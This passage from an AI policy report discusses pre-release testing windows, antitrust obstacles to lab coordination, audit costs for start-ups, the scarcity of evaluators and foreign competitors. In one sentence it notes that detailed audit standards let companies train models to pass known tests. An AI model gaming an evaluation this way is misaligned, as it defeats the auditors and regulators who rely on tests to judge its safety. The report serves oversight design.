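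Companies could try to agree on a window themselves, but competition law makes this risky. When rivals agree to hold back their products, customers have less choice and may pay more, whatever the reason for the agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists limits on output and the exchange of sensitive information among the possible legal problems. Fear of an investigation can stop companies from cooperating even when it would be legal. American regulators' general guidelines on working with competitors, issued in 2000, no longer applied after 2024.

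Companies can do some joint work without agreeing on when to release models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead proposes clearer guidance and new legal protection modelled on existing rules for joint research. The protection would have to be narrow, because leading companies could misuse it to delay a smaller rival with a better or cheaper model. A window set by law avoids most of this problem, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other.

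### Small companies, scarce experts and rivals abroad

A $600,000 audit would be a tiny share of OpenAI's revenue but 6% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that some small companies might decide not to launch a product. Their proposal covers only general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best systems. Regulators could more simply exempt companies with low revenue, but that would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model. Quickly exempting low-risk companies might work better, provided the regulator has staff who can identify them.

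Expertise may be harder to find than money. According to Mother Jones, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than human researchers'. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

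A team of six is already a large commitment for an evaluator. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo had 15 to 20. If those numbers haven't changed much, six people are 12% to 29% of METR's staff and 30% to 40% of Apollo's. A law that suddenly required deep audits of every company would probably produce many shallow ones. Starting with the most capable companies and raising the required level as evaluators train more people would reduce that risk, but other companies would get less scrutiny for some years.

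Detailed standards can also turn an audit into box-ticking, because companies that know every question in advance can train their models to pass. But vague criteria make it easier for a friendly auditor to excuse a bad result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process while choosing some of their own measures and keeping some tests secret.

The strongest objection to a rule that applies in only one country is that rivals elsewhere don't have to follow it. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, they knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release, and neither Meta nor the Chinese companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice. In the example of two rivals, having to test for 32 days while a foreign competitor tests for 14 costs a company $158 million, $31 million more than if it could match the competitor. A country can avoid much of this disadvantage by applying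 the rule to every model sold there, wherever its maker is based, but such a rule is much harder to enforce for models that anyone can download.
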